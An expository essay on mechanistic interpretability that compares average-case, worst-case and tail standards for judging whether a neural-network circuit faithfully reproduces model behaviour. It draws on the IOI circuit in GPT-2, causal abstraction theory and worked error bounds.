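# Average-case and worst-case faithfulness of neural network circuits

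## What it means to say that a circuit implements a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts, and the calculations they perform, produce its outputs. Much of the work concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. To test the claim, researchers neutralise everything outside the circuit and compare the resulting output with that of the full model. If the two are close enough, they say that the circuit "implements" the behaviour.

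People mean different things when they say a circuit is "close enough" to the model. An average-case standard requires only a small expected error over the task distribution, which is the probability distribution over inputs on which researchers make and test the claim. A circuit can meet this standard if it matches the model almost perfectly on most inputs but fails badly on a few. A worst-case standard requires the error to stay within a stated tolerance on every input in a stated domain. A tail standard permits large errors as long as they are rare. The question is which of these standards "implements" should mean, and whether the answer depends on how the circuit will be used.

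### From a transformer to a graph

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Finally, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

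A transformer has separable parts because its components' outputs are added together. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the heads in a layer work independently of one another and that every layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream. Each component's input is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. One can draw the components as nodes, with an edge from each to every later one representing one term in the later component's input. Because the input is a sum, one can replace a single term and leave the others unchanged.

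GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, so 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) puts the number of edges at 32,491. There are so many because each head has three inputs (the query and the key, which determine where it reads from, and the value, which determines what it copies), and each input gets an edge from every upstream node. Researchers can also use a finer graph, with a node for each neuron or for each head at each token position, and a circuit is always defined relative to the chosen graph.

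### The running example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). In a typical prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences by filling the slots in 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and this procedure defines their task distribution. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

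A simple procedure solves the task. It lists the names so far, removes any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 attention heads, and its main groups correspond to those steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use that signal to steer later heads away from "John", and the later heads copy the remaining name to the output. If each head at each token position counts as a separate node, the circuit contains 1.1% of the nodes.

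Two other tasks are common in this literature. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. In the docstring task, a four-layer attention-only transformer has to continue the documentation of a Python function with the name of the next undescribed parameter.

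### How ablation isolates a circuit

A circuit's components take input from the rest of the model, so the circuit can't run on its own. Researchers supply that input through ablation, which replaces the activations (the computed values) of the components outside the circuit so that only the circuit responds to the model's input. The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, and suggested that later components may rely on the average activation as a built-in constant. They used averages instead, computed over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names.

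Most later work uses resample ablation, which takes the replacement activations from a run of the model on another input, the corrupted input. For the Mary-and-John prompt, the corrupted input might have Sally giving the drink, which leaves no reason to prefer Mary over John. The researcher first runs the model on the corrupted input and stores every activation. Then she runs it on the clean prompt, but assembles the input to each component $v$ edge by edge:

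$$\text{input to } v=\sum_{u\to v}\big[\,i_{uv}\,z_u+(1-i_{uv})\,z'_u\,\big]$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its stored output from the corrupted run, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. If the circuit contains every edge, this is the full model run on the clean prompt, and if it contains no edges, it is the full model run on the corrupted prompt. When the circuit has a few hundred edges, nearly every edge in the model carries information from the corrupted prompt, and the circuit still has to produce the right answer for the clean one.

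Resample ablation only removes what differs between the two inputs. A name comes next in both sentences, so the ablated parts still carry that information, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, concluded that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Their example was a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so there was no doubt about what it computed. In the program, one of its edges carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. That edge has to be in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, so the "true" circuit differed between the two methods even though the model and the program were the same.

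### Measuring the match

Faithfulness is the degree to which the model still reproduces its full output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways.

The logit difference is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer, in our example the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues averaged it over the task distribution, once for the full model and once for the circuit. The circuit's average was 87% of the model's. The logit difference is easy to interpret, but it depends on only two tokens. It could stay the same even if ablation made "the" score higher than both names.

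KL divergence takes in the whole vocabulary. It is a non-negative measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only if they are equal. If the full model gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the circuit gives it $Q(t)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

For example, when the model is certain of one token, the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the circuit assigns to that token. A divergence of 0.01 then means the circuit assigns it a probability of 99%, while a divergence of 5 means 0.7%, so in practice the circuit gives a different answer.

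*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a search method based on this measure. ACDC goes through the edges backwards from the output and deletes each one whose removal raises the average divergence by less than a threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still uses this set-up, defining a circuit over heads and MLPs with resample ablation and computing the divergence at the last position of the prompt.

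A circuit's faithfulness is measured against the model's output, which can differ from the correct answer. GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the correct one on 0.7% of IOI sentences, and a faithful circuit should do the same on those sentences. Scoring the circuit by task accuracy would reward it for departing from the model there. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores a circuit by comparing its output with the model's on each input, including those the model gets wrong.

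Saying that a circuit "implements" a behaviour sounds like a claim about how the model computes something. Even perfect agreement in outputs wouldn't establish that claim, since two different procedures can give the same results. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats a match in outputs as a crude surrogate for a match in algorithm, and warns that agreement on a single input is very weak evidence because two quite different functions can happen to agree at that point. This is a reason to test on many inputs, but it doesn't settle how to combine the results.

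### The two hidden quantifiers

Write $M(x)$ for the full model's output on a clean input $x$, and $C(x,\tilde{x})$ for the circuit's output on $x$ when the ablated parts take their values from a corrupted input $\tilde{x}$. The error is

$$e(x,\tilde{x})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde{x})\big)$$

This is one number for one pair of inputs. The claim "the circuit implements the behaviour" generalises over $x$ and, less obviously, over $\tilde{x}$ or whatever else fills the ablated parts. Each generalisation can mean "on average" or "for all".

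Researchers usually average over both the inputs and the replacement values at once. Conmy and colleagues paired each clean prompt with a corrupted one and took the mean error over the pairs. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of the ablated parts with their averages. Strictly, I think this does not average over replacement values, because it tests only one, the mean activation, and the error there need not equal the mean error across replacement values. The model may never even produce that activation.

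Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) make both quantifiers explicit in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. For each of the three tasks, they crossed 1,000 clean inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones, computed the error for all million pairs, and looked at the maximum and the high percentiles. They also loosened the pairing. In the original IOI data, a corrupted sentence kept the place and the object of its clean partner and changed only the names, whereas they let everything vary. They argue that the published explanation of the circuit doesn't mention places or objects, so it shouldn't matter what information the ablated parts carry about them. One could reply that researchers found and tested these circuits under the narrower pairing and never claimed more. Both positions seem reasonable, and the sentence "this circuit implements IOI" doesn't settle which of them applies.

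*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a "for all" version of each quantifier, for image models whose inputs vary continuously. A circuit is input-robust if, with the ablated parts fixed at one value, its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model's output for every input in a region, such as every image within a small distance of some given images. It is patching-robust if, on a finite list of inputs, its output stays within $\delta$ of the model's for all values of the ablated parts that the model could produce on some input in the region. The two properties are separate, and a researcher can require either or both.

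A "for all" claim also needs a domain. For IOI, the domain could be every sentence that the 15 templates can generate, or every English sentence in which one of two names occurs twice, and a circuit might pass on one and fail on the other. An average likewise needs a distribution, which gives each input a weight. A rare input therefore hardly affects the average, but in a worst-case test it counts as much as any other input.

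### One circuit, several verdicts

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on 1,000 equally likely inputs, each paired with a fixed corrupted input so that only the first quantifier applies. The KL divergence is 0.01 on 990 of the inputs and 5 on the other 10. The researcher will tolerate an error of 0.1.

| Standard | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.0599 | Passes |
| Maximum error | 5 | Fails by a factor of 50 |
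| Share of inputs with error above 1 | 1% | Passes if 1 in 100 may fail, fails if only 1 in 1,000 may |
| 99th percentile (the 990th smallest error) | 0.01 | Passes with room to spare |

The mean is (990 × 0.01 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.0599, and the ten bad inputs contribute 83% of it. A second circuit with an error of exactly 0.0599 on every input would have the same mean and no bad inputs. Because KL divergence can't be negative, a mean of 0.0599 does guarantee that at most about 6% of inputs have an error above 1, but it doesn't guarantee that none do.

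The percentile is 0.01, and it would still be 0.01 if the error on each of the ten failures were 500. With an eleventh failure, it would jump to 5. Anyone who reports a percentile has in effect decided in advance how many failures to ignore.

Averaging over corrupted inputs can also hide large errors, even when no clean input is worse than the others. Suppose that for each of the 1,000 inputs, 99% of the possible corrupted inputs give an error of 0.01 and the remaining 1% give an error of 5. The overall mean is again 0.0599. The circuit is then within tolerance on every clean input if we average over the corrupted inputs, which sounds like a worst-case result, but on none of them if every corrupted input has to count.

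### What each side wants from the word

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The disagreement is about what a circuit is for.

Researchers who are content with averages generally want to know what the model mainly does on a task. Wang and colleagues said their circuit completes most of the IOI task, and Hanna and colleagues described the greater-than circuit as mostly sufficient. On this view, an explanation of a neural network is an approximation, like any other scientific model, and a 1% failure rate is a fact to report alongside it. Miller and colleagues criticize how the field measures faithfulness, but they accept that faithfulness comes in degrees and that any interpretation will miss something. They still want researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

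Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider this average-case standard too relaxed. They argue that if the circuit and the model disagree on some fraction of the inputs, we can't say that we truly understand the model, because those may be the inputs on which an otherwise inactive component outside the circuit produces the behaviour. Ten failures among 1,000 inputs might be noise if they are scattered at random, but if all ten involve the same kind of object, they suggest that the circuit is missing part of the mechanism. The mean is 0.0599 in both cases. They also argue that the average offers no guarantee when an adversary, or an optimisation process that searches for edge cases, selects the inputs, because it describes only what happens when inputs arrive with the frequencies of the task distribution.

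## Definitions from the theory of causal abstraction

The choice between averages and guarantees comes up whenever people describe a complicated system with a simpler causal model, as when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of the motion of its molecules. Causal abstraction is a relation in which a simpler causal model predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines several senses in which such a prediction can be nearly right, and the definitions state what is averaged over and what must hold in every case.

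### Two routes to one outcome

A causal model has variables and equations, and each equation computes one variable from others. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and a context assigns a value to each of these. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values, overriding their equations.

Beckers and colleagues use the example of the climate of the equatorial Pacific. The detailed (low-level) model contains wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many locations, and the wind affects the temperature. The simple (high-level) model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, with far fewer possible values. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. Three maps translate from the low-level model to the high-level one: $\tau$ for states, $\tau_U$ for contexts, and $\omega$ for interventions.

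There are then two routes from a low-level intervention to a high-level outcome. One can carry out the intervention in the detailed model and summarise the result, or one can translate the intervention first and let the simple model compute the result. The abstraction is exact if both routes give the same answer for every context $u$ and every allowed intervention $i$:

$$\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big)=M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega(i)\big)$$

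The definition needs the word "allowed" because many interventions have no counterpart in the other model. Changing the wind at one location might set only part of the high-level wind variable. In the other direction, it is unclear what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant. So even the exact definition is a "for all" claim over a stated domain of interventions, which the modeller chooses.

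A circuit claim fits this scheme. The network is the detailed model, the clean input $x$ is the context, and the intervention overwrites everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted input $\tilde{x}$. (If the circuit consists of edges, each edge's contribution counts as a variable.) The simple model leaves out everything outside the circuit, so the intervention doesn't affect it and its predicted output is still $M(x)$. The detailed model's output is $C(x,\tilde{x})$. The error $e(x,\tilde{x})$ is the gap between these two outputs, and the abstraction is exact if the error is zero for every pair. The IOI circuit is not exact, since its average logit difference is smaller than the full network's, so the useful question is how to measure the error.

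### Four measures of the gap

Beckers and colleagues start from a distance $d$ between two high-level states. They leave the choice of $d$ open because it depends on the application: a researcher who doesn't care about one of the variables can give it a weight of zero. Circuit researchers make the same kind of choice when they pick the logit difference or KL divergence. Strictly, KL divergence isn't a distance in the sense that Beckers and colleagues require, since swapping the two distributions changes its value, but nothing that follows depends on this. Write the gap between the two routes as

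$$D(u,i)=d\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\;M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\omega(i)\big)\Big)$$

Their first measure is the maximum. For two models that have the same variables and differ only in their equations, it is the largest distance between the two models' predictions over all contexts and allowed interventions. For a detailed and a simple model it is

$$\min_{\tau_U}\;\max_{i,\,u}\;D(u,i)$$

If this quantity is at most $\alpha$, every prediction of the simple model is within $\alpha$ of the truth. The definition takes a minimum over the ways to match contexts because Beckers and colleagues consider the matching secondary and use whichever works best. A neural network doesn't need this minimum, because we already know which inputs correspond.

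The other measures need a probability distribution $\Pr(u)$ over contexts. The second replaces the maximum over contexts with an expectation but keeps the maximum over interventions:

$$\min_{\tau_U}\;\max_{i}\;\sum_u \Pr(u)\,D(u,i)$$

The third is for someone who worries about serious errors and doesn't mind small ones. It is the probability of an error of at least $\beta$, again under the worst intervention. For two models $M_1$ and $M_2$ with the same variables,

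$$\max_i\;\Pr\big(\{u : d(M_1(u,i),M_2(u,i))\ge\beta\}\big)$$

Beckers and colleagues note that the version for abstractions is analogous. This is a tail standard in the sense of the previous section.

The fourth adds a distribution over interventions. One high-level intervention $j$ can usually be carried out in many low-level ways, and $\Pr(i\mid j)$ is the probability that the low-level intervention $i$ is the one that actually happens:

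$$\min_{\tau_U}\;\max_{j}\;\sum_u \Pr(u)\sum_i \Pr(i\mid j)\,D(u,i)$$

For a circuit, the only high-level intervention is "do nothing", and its low-level versions are the different corrupted inputs. The maximum over $j$ therefore has no effect, and the formula reduces to the mean over clean and corrupted inputs.

The four measures can disagree in ways that a single average or maximum would not show. Suppose a researcher pairs each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, and the error is 5 on 1% of the million pairs and 0.01 on the rest. The large errors could all come from ten corrupted inputs that cause them on every clean input. They could also be spread evenly, so that each corrupted input causes a large error on ten clean inputs and each clean input has a large error with ten corrupted ones.

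| Measure | Ten corrupted inputs cause every failure | Failures spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over both | 5 | 5 |
| Mean over clean inputs, for the worst corrupted input | 5 | 0.0599 |
| Share of clean inputs with error of at least 1, for the worst corrupted input | 100% | 1% |
| Mean over both | 0.0599 | 0.0599 |

The overall mean and the overall maximum are the same in both versions. Only the two mixed measures distinguish a circuit that a few particular corrupted inputs reliably break from one with scattered failures. The order of operations also matters, because the mixed measures pair the same corrupted input with every clean input. If the researcher instead paired each clean input with its own worst corrupted input and then took the mean, the result would be 5 in both versions.

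Explaining a circuit often involves a further step, describing in words what it does, as Wang and colleagues did after reducing GPT-2 small to a circuit. For this kind of two-step approximation, Beckers and colleagues prove that if the reduced model is always within $\alpha$ of the original, and the high-level description fits the reduced model exactly, then the description is within $k\alpha$ of the original, where $k$ is the largest factor by which the summary $\tau$ magnifies a difference. This factor can be large. Suppose $\tau$ records only which name has the higher logit, and a wrong name counts as an error of 1. On a prompt where "Mary" leads "John" by 0.01, a change of 0.02 in the logit difference can reverse the answer, so $k$ is at least 50. Even if a circuit stays close to the model's logits on every input, a verbal explanation that fits the circuit can therefore be wrong about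 the model on some inputs.

### When to leave out the rare cases

Beckers and colleagues introduced the fourth measure because they had doubts about the second, which takes the worst low-level intervention. They argue that taking the worst case often defeats the purpose of an abstraction, which is to let people exclude rare boundary cases.

Their first example is the ideal gas law, which physicists often take to apply only to a gas in equilibrium, so its failure for a gas in some very unusual transitional state doesn't count against it. Their second example is a person who sets a room to 70°F. In principle, a heater could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, so that the mean kinetic energy of the air matches 70°F, but that isn't what people mean by setting the temperature of a room. They may also know that the heater has a fan, which makes a fairly even spread of heat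 much more likely, and $\Pr(i\mid j)$ can represent that knowledge.

This is a good argument for not applying the maximum to everything imaginable, but the examples support two different remedies. The gas law example restricts the domain. One can still require the law to hold to a stated accuracy in every case within that domain, so the example is compatible with a worst-case standard. The heated room example keeps the odd case in the domain but gives it a tiny weight, which is a move to averages. A researcher who claims only that a circuit handles sentences from the 15 IOI templates is restricting the domain, as the physicist does with the gas law. That restriction alone does not justify ignoring failures on sentences that the templates generate.

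The weights in the heated room example come from knowledge of how heaters and air behave, whereas the distribution over corrupted inputs in a circuit experiment usually comes from a script that the researcher wrote. That distribution may resemble the conditions in which someone will later rely on the circuit, but this needs a separate argument.

Beckers and colleagues also justify averaging on the grounds that people often can't observe how a high-level intervention happens at the low level. Neural networks differ from gases and rooms in this respect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), who develop the theory for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can measure and set a network's internal variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. A researcher can build the equivalent of the superheated corner and see what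 happens. The remaining argument for averaging is that some inputs are too strange to matter. The adversary from the previous section is the obvious counterexample, because they look for strange inputs.

### Interchange interventions in neural networks

Geiger and colleagues define an approximate transformation by three choices: a function that scores how similar two high-level states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that turns the resulting scores into one number. With $\mathrm{Sim}$ for the score, $P$ for the distribution and $\mathbb{S}$ for the statistic, and with the inputs now set by intervention as well, the measure is

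$$\mathbb{S}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(M_L(i)),\,M_H(\omega(i))\big)\Big]$$

The statistic could be a mean, a percentile or a minimum, so the definition doesn't favour any of the standards. Geiger and colleagues use the expected value in their own examples, but mention that Beckers and colleagues used the maximum distance.

In one of these examples, the average error is a value that the error never takes. The detailed model adds whole numbers, the simple model adds only multiples of ten, and we translate from the detailed model to the simple one by rounding down to a multiple of ten. The detailed model adds 17 and 25 to get 42, which rounds down to 40, while the simple model adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The two results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, and otherwise agree. If all pairs of last digits are equally likely, they differ in 45 cases out of 100,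 so the expected error is 4.5, although the actual error is always 0 or 10.

For neural networks, the interventions of interest are mostly interchange interventions, which set an internal variable to the value it takes on a different input. The model runs on the base input, and the new value comes from the source input. Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm stores whether each pair matches in a separate internal variable, then compares the two variables.

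In the base input "triangle, triangle; triangle, square", the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input "square, triangle; triangle, triangle", the first pair doesn't match. Copying the first variable from the source run into the base run makes the algorithm compute its answer as if neither pair matched, so the answer changes to "true". If a network implements the algorithm, some group of its neurons should represent that variable, and copying their activations from the source run into the base run should also change the network's answer to "true".

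With three shapes and four positions, there are only $3^4=81$ inputs. Swapping one variable gives 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping both variables from separate sources gives 531,441. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement the algorithm. Because the domain is so small, they could check by computer that every one of these swaps had the predicted effect.

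Interchange intervention accuracy is the corresponding measure for networks that don't match perfectly. It is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network and algorithm agree on the output after } i\,\big]\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the accuracy is an average. If the accuracy is exactly 1, and the distribution gives every intervention in a finite domain nonzero probability, then no intervention fails. Any lower score, even 0.99, gives no such guarantee. The measure also compares only final outputs, while exact abstraction requires the internal variables to agree as well.

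Geiger and colleagues assign a high-level meaning to a pattern of activations only if some input produces that pattern. The mean activations that Wang and colleagues used for ablation would therefore generally fall outside the domain of this mapping.

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the measure to a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter language model Alpaca. Wu and colleagues instructed Alpaca to say "yes" only if an amount of money fell between two bounds, such as $1.30 and $8.55. They wrote four algorithms that solve this task perfectly, and for each one they trained a search procedure to find the directions in Alpaca's activations that best matched the algorithm's internal variables. The two algorithms that check the amount against one or both bounds reached an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.85, compared with about 0.50 for random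 directions. The other two, which use the midpoint of the range or treat the range as a single unit, peaked at around 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for random directions. Wu and colleagues called the first two highly accurate hypotheses about how Alpaca solves the task.

On an average-case reading, that seems fair. Alpaca answered only 85% of the questions correctly, and an algorithm that is always correct can't match the network when it makes a mistake, so 0.85 is close to the best score one could expect. On a worst-case reading, the algorithms fail because they mispredict roughly one swap in seven. Some of those failures are probably due to Alpaca's own errors, but the algorithm and the network still differ in those cases. Wu and colleagues had already narrowed the domain to ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside them.

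Their formula for the accuracy sums over all pairs of base and source. With prices in whole cents, the permitted amounts and ranges make about 250 million different questions, and therefore about $6\times10^{16}$ pairs. An exhaustive check like the one for the 81 inputs is infeasible even for this narrow task, so any reported accuracy is an estimate from a sample.

### Expectation, supremum and the ground between

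Outside interpretability, researchers who study causal abstraction have used both average-case and worst-case measures. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023) used a worst-case measure in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*. In their example, two laboratories study lung cancer. One records smoking, tar deposits and cancer, and the other leaves out the tar. To combine their data, the laboratories need a map from the detailed model to the simpler one. For each choice of variables to intervene on and variables to observe, Zennaro and colleagues compare two distributions of outcomes. They get one by intervening in the detailed model and then applying the map, and the other by applying the map first and then intervening in the simpler model. They measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon distance, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence.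 The overall error is the supremum of these distances, which for a finite set is the maximum. They call it the worst-case error, and allow the modeller to restrict it to relevant interventions.

This "worst case" is taken over interventions, not individual cases. Two models can predict the same cancer rate among smokers but differ on which smokers will develop cancer. This kind of match would be of little use for a circuit, which could output "Mary" and "John" as often as the model does but on the wrong prompts. One must therefore check what a supremum ranges over before treating it as a guarantee about every input.

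Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) review these choices in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*. They say that the early frameworks took the maximum over interventions, and later ones also used the expectation. They note that weights are useful in policy-making, where some interventions matter more than others because they are cheaper or more likely to happen. They also separate the question of how to combine errors over interventions from the question of how to combine them over environments, which earlier definitions had treated as one. An environment is a probability distribution over contexts, so for a circuit it is the task distribution.

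Their own proposal takes the expectation over interventions and the supremum over environments, but only over environments near the observed one. They search for the matrix $T$ that translates low-level states into high-level states with the smallest possible error in the worst nearby environment:

$$\min_{T}\;\sup_{\rho\,\in\,B_\varepsilon(\hat\rho)}\;\mathbb{E}_{i\sim q}\big[e_T(\rho,i)\big]$$

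Here $\hat\rho$ is the observed environment, $q$ is a distribution over interventions, and $B_\varepsilon(\hat\rho)$ contains every environment within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the observed one. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Within a radius of 1, one can move every data point by 1, or move 1% of them by 10 and leave the rest in place. At $\varepsilon=0$, the requirement covers only the observed environment, and as $\varepsilon$ grows, it approaches consistency in every environment.

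In simulations with linear models, an ordinary method with $\varepsilon=0$ did slightly better than the robust one on clean test data, but the robust one did better as Felekis and colleagues added noise. The largest gain came on coloured images of handwritten digits with every test image corrupted, where the mean error was about 22,201 for the ordinary method, 215 for the robust method with a radius from theory, and 48 with the best radius that Felekis and colleagues tried. On data from battery manufacturing, the corresponding errors were 320, 297 and 268, with standard deviations of around 150, so the difference is hard to distinguish from random variation.

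These test results are themselves averages. The guarantee comes from a theorem. Let $r_\ell$ and $r_h$ be the largest total disturbances that one permits to the low-level and high-level data, let $Z_i$ be the mismatch between the two routes on the undisturbed data under intervention $i$, and let $\|T\|_2$ be the largest factor by which $T$ can stretch a vector. Then the expected squared error stays below

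$$\mathbb{E}_{i\sim q}\Big[\big(r_h+\|Z_i\|_F+r_\ell\,\|T\|_2\big)^2\Big]$$

for every disturbance within the permitted size, where $\|Z_i\|_F$ measures the total size of the mismatch. A circuit researcher can't simply borrow this result. Felekis and colleagues restrict it to linear translations between the models, and their method needs the causal graphs and the map between interventions. Their rule for choosing a radius that covers the true environment also becomes impractical in high dimensions. The radius shrinks with the number of samples $N$ like $N^{-1/d}$ for $d$ variables, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as much data. That is 64 times for their lung cancer simulation with six variables, and far beyond reach for the hundreds of dimensions in a language model's activations. But the form of the guarantee is useful. It concerns a mean, and it holds for a whole set of distributions instead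 of just one.

### What a small average guarantees

A circuit's mean error on the task distribution alone limits its error on individual inputs and under other distributions, as long as the error can't be negative. KL divergence meets this condition, but the gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the model's does not, because excesses on some inputs cancel shortfalls on others. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$, $e(x)$ the error on it, and $\bar e=\sum_x P(x)\,e(x)$ the mean error. If the corrupted input also varies, $x$ can stand for a pair of clean and corrupted inputs.

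The first bound limits how common large errors can be. Inputs with an error of at least $t$ contribute at least $t$ times their total probability to the mean, and the remaining inputs can't contribute less than zero. Therefore

$$\Pr\big(e(x)\ge t\big)\;\le\;\frac{\bar e}{t}$$

This is Markov's inequality. In the previous section's example, where ten of 1,000 inputs are bad, the mean error is 0.0599. The bound allows at most 1.2% of inputs to have an error of 5 or more, and the true share is 1%. The bound is much looser at the researcher's tolerance of 0.1, where it allows almost 60% of inputs to exceed the tolerance although the true share is still 1%.

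The same reasoning applied to a single input gives

$$e(x)\;\le\;\frac{\bar e}{P(x)}$$

With 1,000 equally likely inputs, the mean of 0.0599 guarantees only that no error exceeds 59.9. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on every input, the mean would have to be at most 0.0001, or at most 0.000001 with 100,000 equally likely inputs. An average can therefore bound the worst-case error, but a given average provides a looser bound when the task is more varied, and no bound for inputs that the task distribution never generates.

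The third bound concerns a change of distribution. Suppose the circuit will face inputs from a new distribution $Q$, and $Q$ makes no input more than $r$ times as likely as it was before. Then

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,e(x)\;\le\;\sum_x r\,P(x)\,e(x)\;=\;r\,\bar e$$

If the ten bad inputs go from 1% of the total to 10%, then $r=10$ and the bound is 0.599. The new mean is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times5=0.509$. The bound is slightly too high because it also multiplies the probability of the good inputs by ten, although they have become less likely.

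For a given $r$, the new mean is highest when the inputs with the largest errors each become $r$ times as likely, starting from the worst, until the probabilities sum to 1. If the inputs were originally equally likely, this mean is the average error on the worst $1/r$ of them, which is known in finance as expected shortfall.

| Largest permitted increase $r$ | Bound $r\bar e$ | Highest mean actually possible |
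|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0599 | 0.0599 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.509 |
| 100 | 5.99 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 59.9 | 5 |

The highest possible mean is the ordinary average at $r=1$ and the maximum for $r \ge 100$. Values of $r$ in between give a family of tail standards, and to choose among them a researcher has to state how far the task distribution might shift. If an adversary always submits the same input, which originally had probability $p$, that input's probability rises by a factor of $1/p$, and the third bound becomes the second.

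For interchange intervention accuracy, the error is 1 for a failed swap and 0 for a successful one, so the score of about 0.85 for the best hypotheses about Alpaca corresponds to a mean error of about 0.15. If a new distribution made every failed swap about 6.7 times as likely, all of its swaps would fail, so even a moderate shift could reduce the score to zero. If the new distribution includes inputs that the old one never generated, no finite $r$ exists, and the old mean error does not bound the new one.

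## What averaged tests show and what they hide

The bounds at the end of the previous section don't apply to the measure that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in it. With $m(x)$ for the model's logit difference on prompt $x$ and $c(x)$ for the circuit's, they called the circuit faithful if

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[m(x)]-\mathbb{E}[c(x)]\,\big|$$

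was small. The model's average was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, which gives the 87% mentioned earlier.

This criterion averages the logit differences of the model and the circuit over all prompts, then subtracts one average from the other. A prompt on which the circuit's logit difference is too large can therefore offset one on which it is too small. Suppose the task has two equally likely prompts, and the model's logit difference is 3 on both, while the circuit's is 1 on the first and 5 on the second. Both averages are 3, so the gap is zero, even though the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt.

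### Three quantities

One can subtract on each prompt first and then average the sizes of the differences, or take the largest of them. The three results always come in the same order:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[m]-\mathbb{E}[c]\,\big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\big|m-c\big|\;\le\;\max_x\big|m(x)-c(x)\big|$$

The left-hand inequality holds because differences of opposite sign can cancel in the average of $m-c$ but not in the average of $|m-c|$. The right-hand inequality holds because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. In the two-prompt case, the three quantities are 0, 2 and 2. The table adds two more circuits for a model whose logit difference is 3 on each of 100 equally likely prompts.

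| Circuit's logit difference | Difference of averages | Average absolute difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on half the prompts, 5 on the other half | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 on every prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 on 98 prompts, 1 on one and 5 on another | 0 | 0.04 | 2 |

By the IOI criterion, the circuit in the top row scores better than the one below it, even though the lower one is closer to the model on every prompt. The bottom row shows a milder problem. Averaging the absolute differences stops the two bad prompts from cancelling out, but the 98 good prompts still keep the average difference low.

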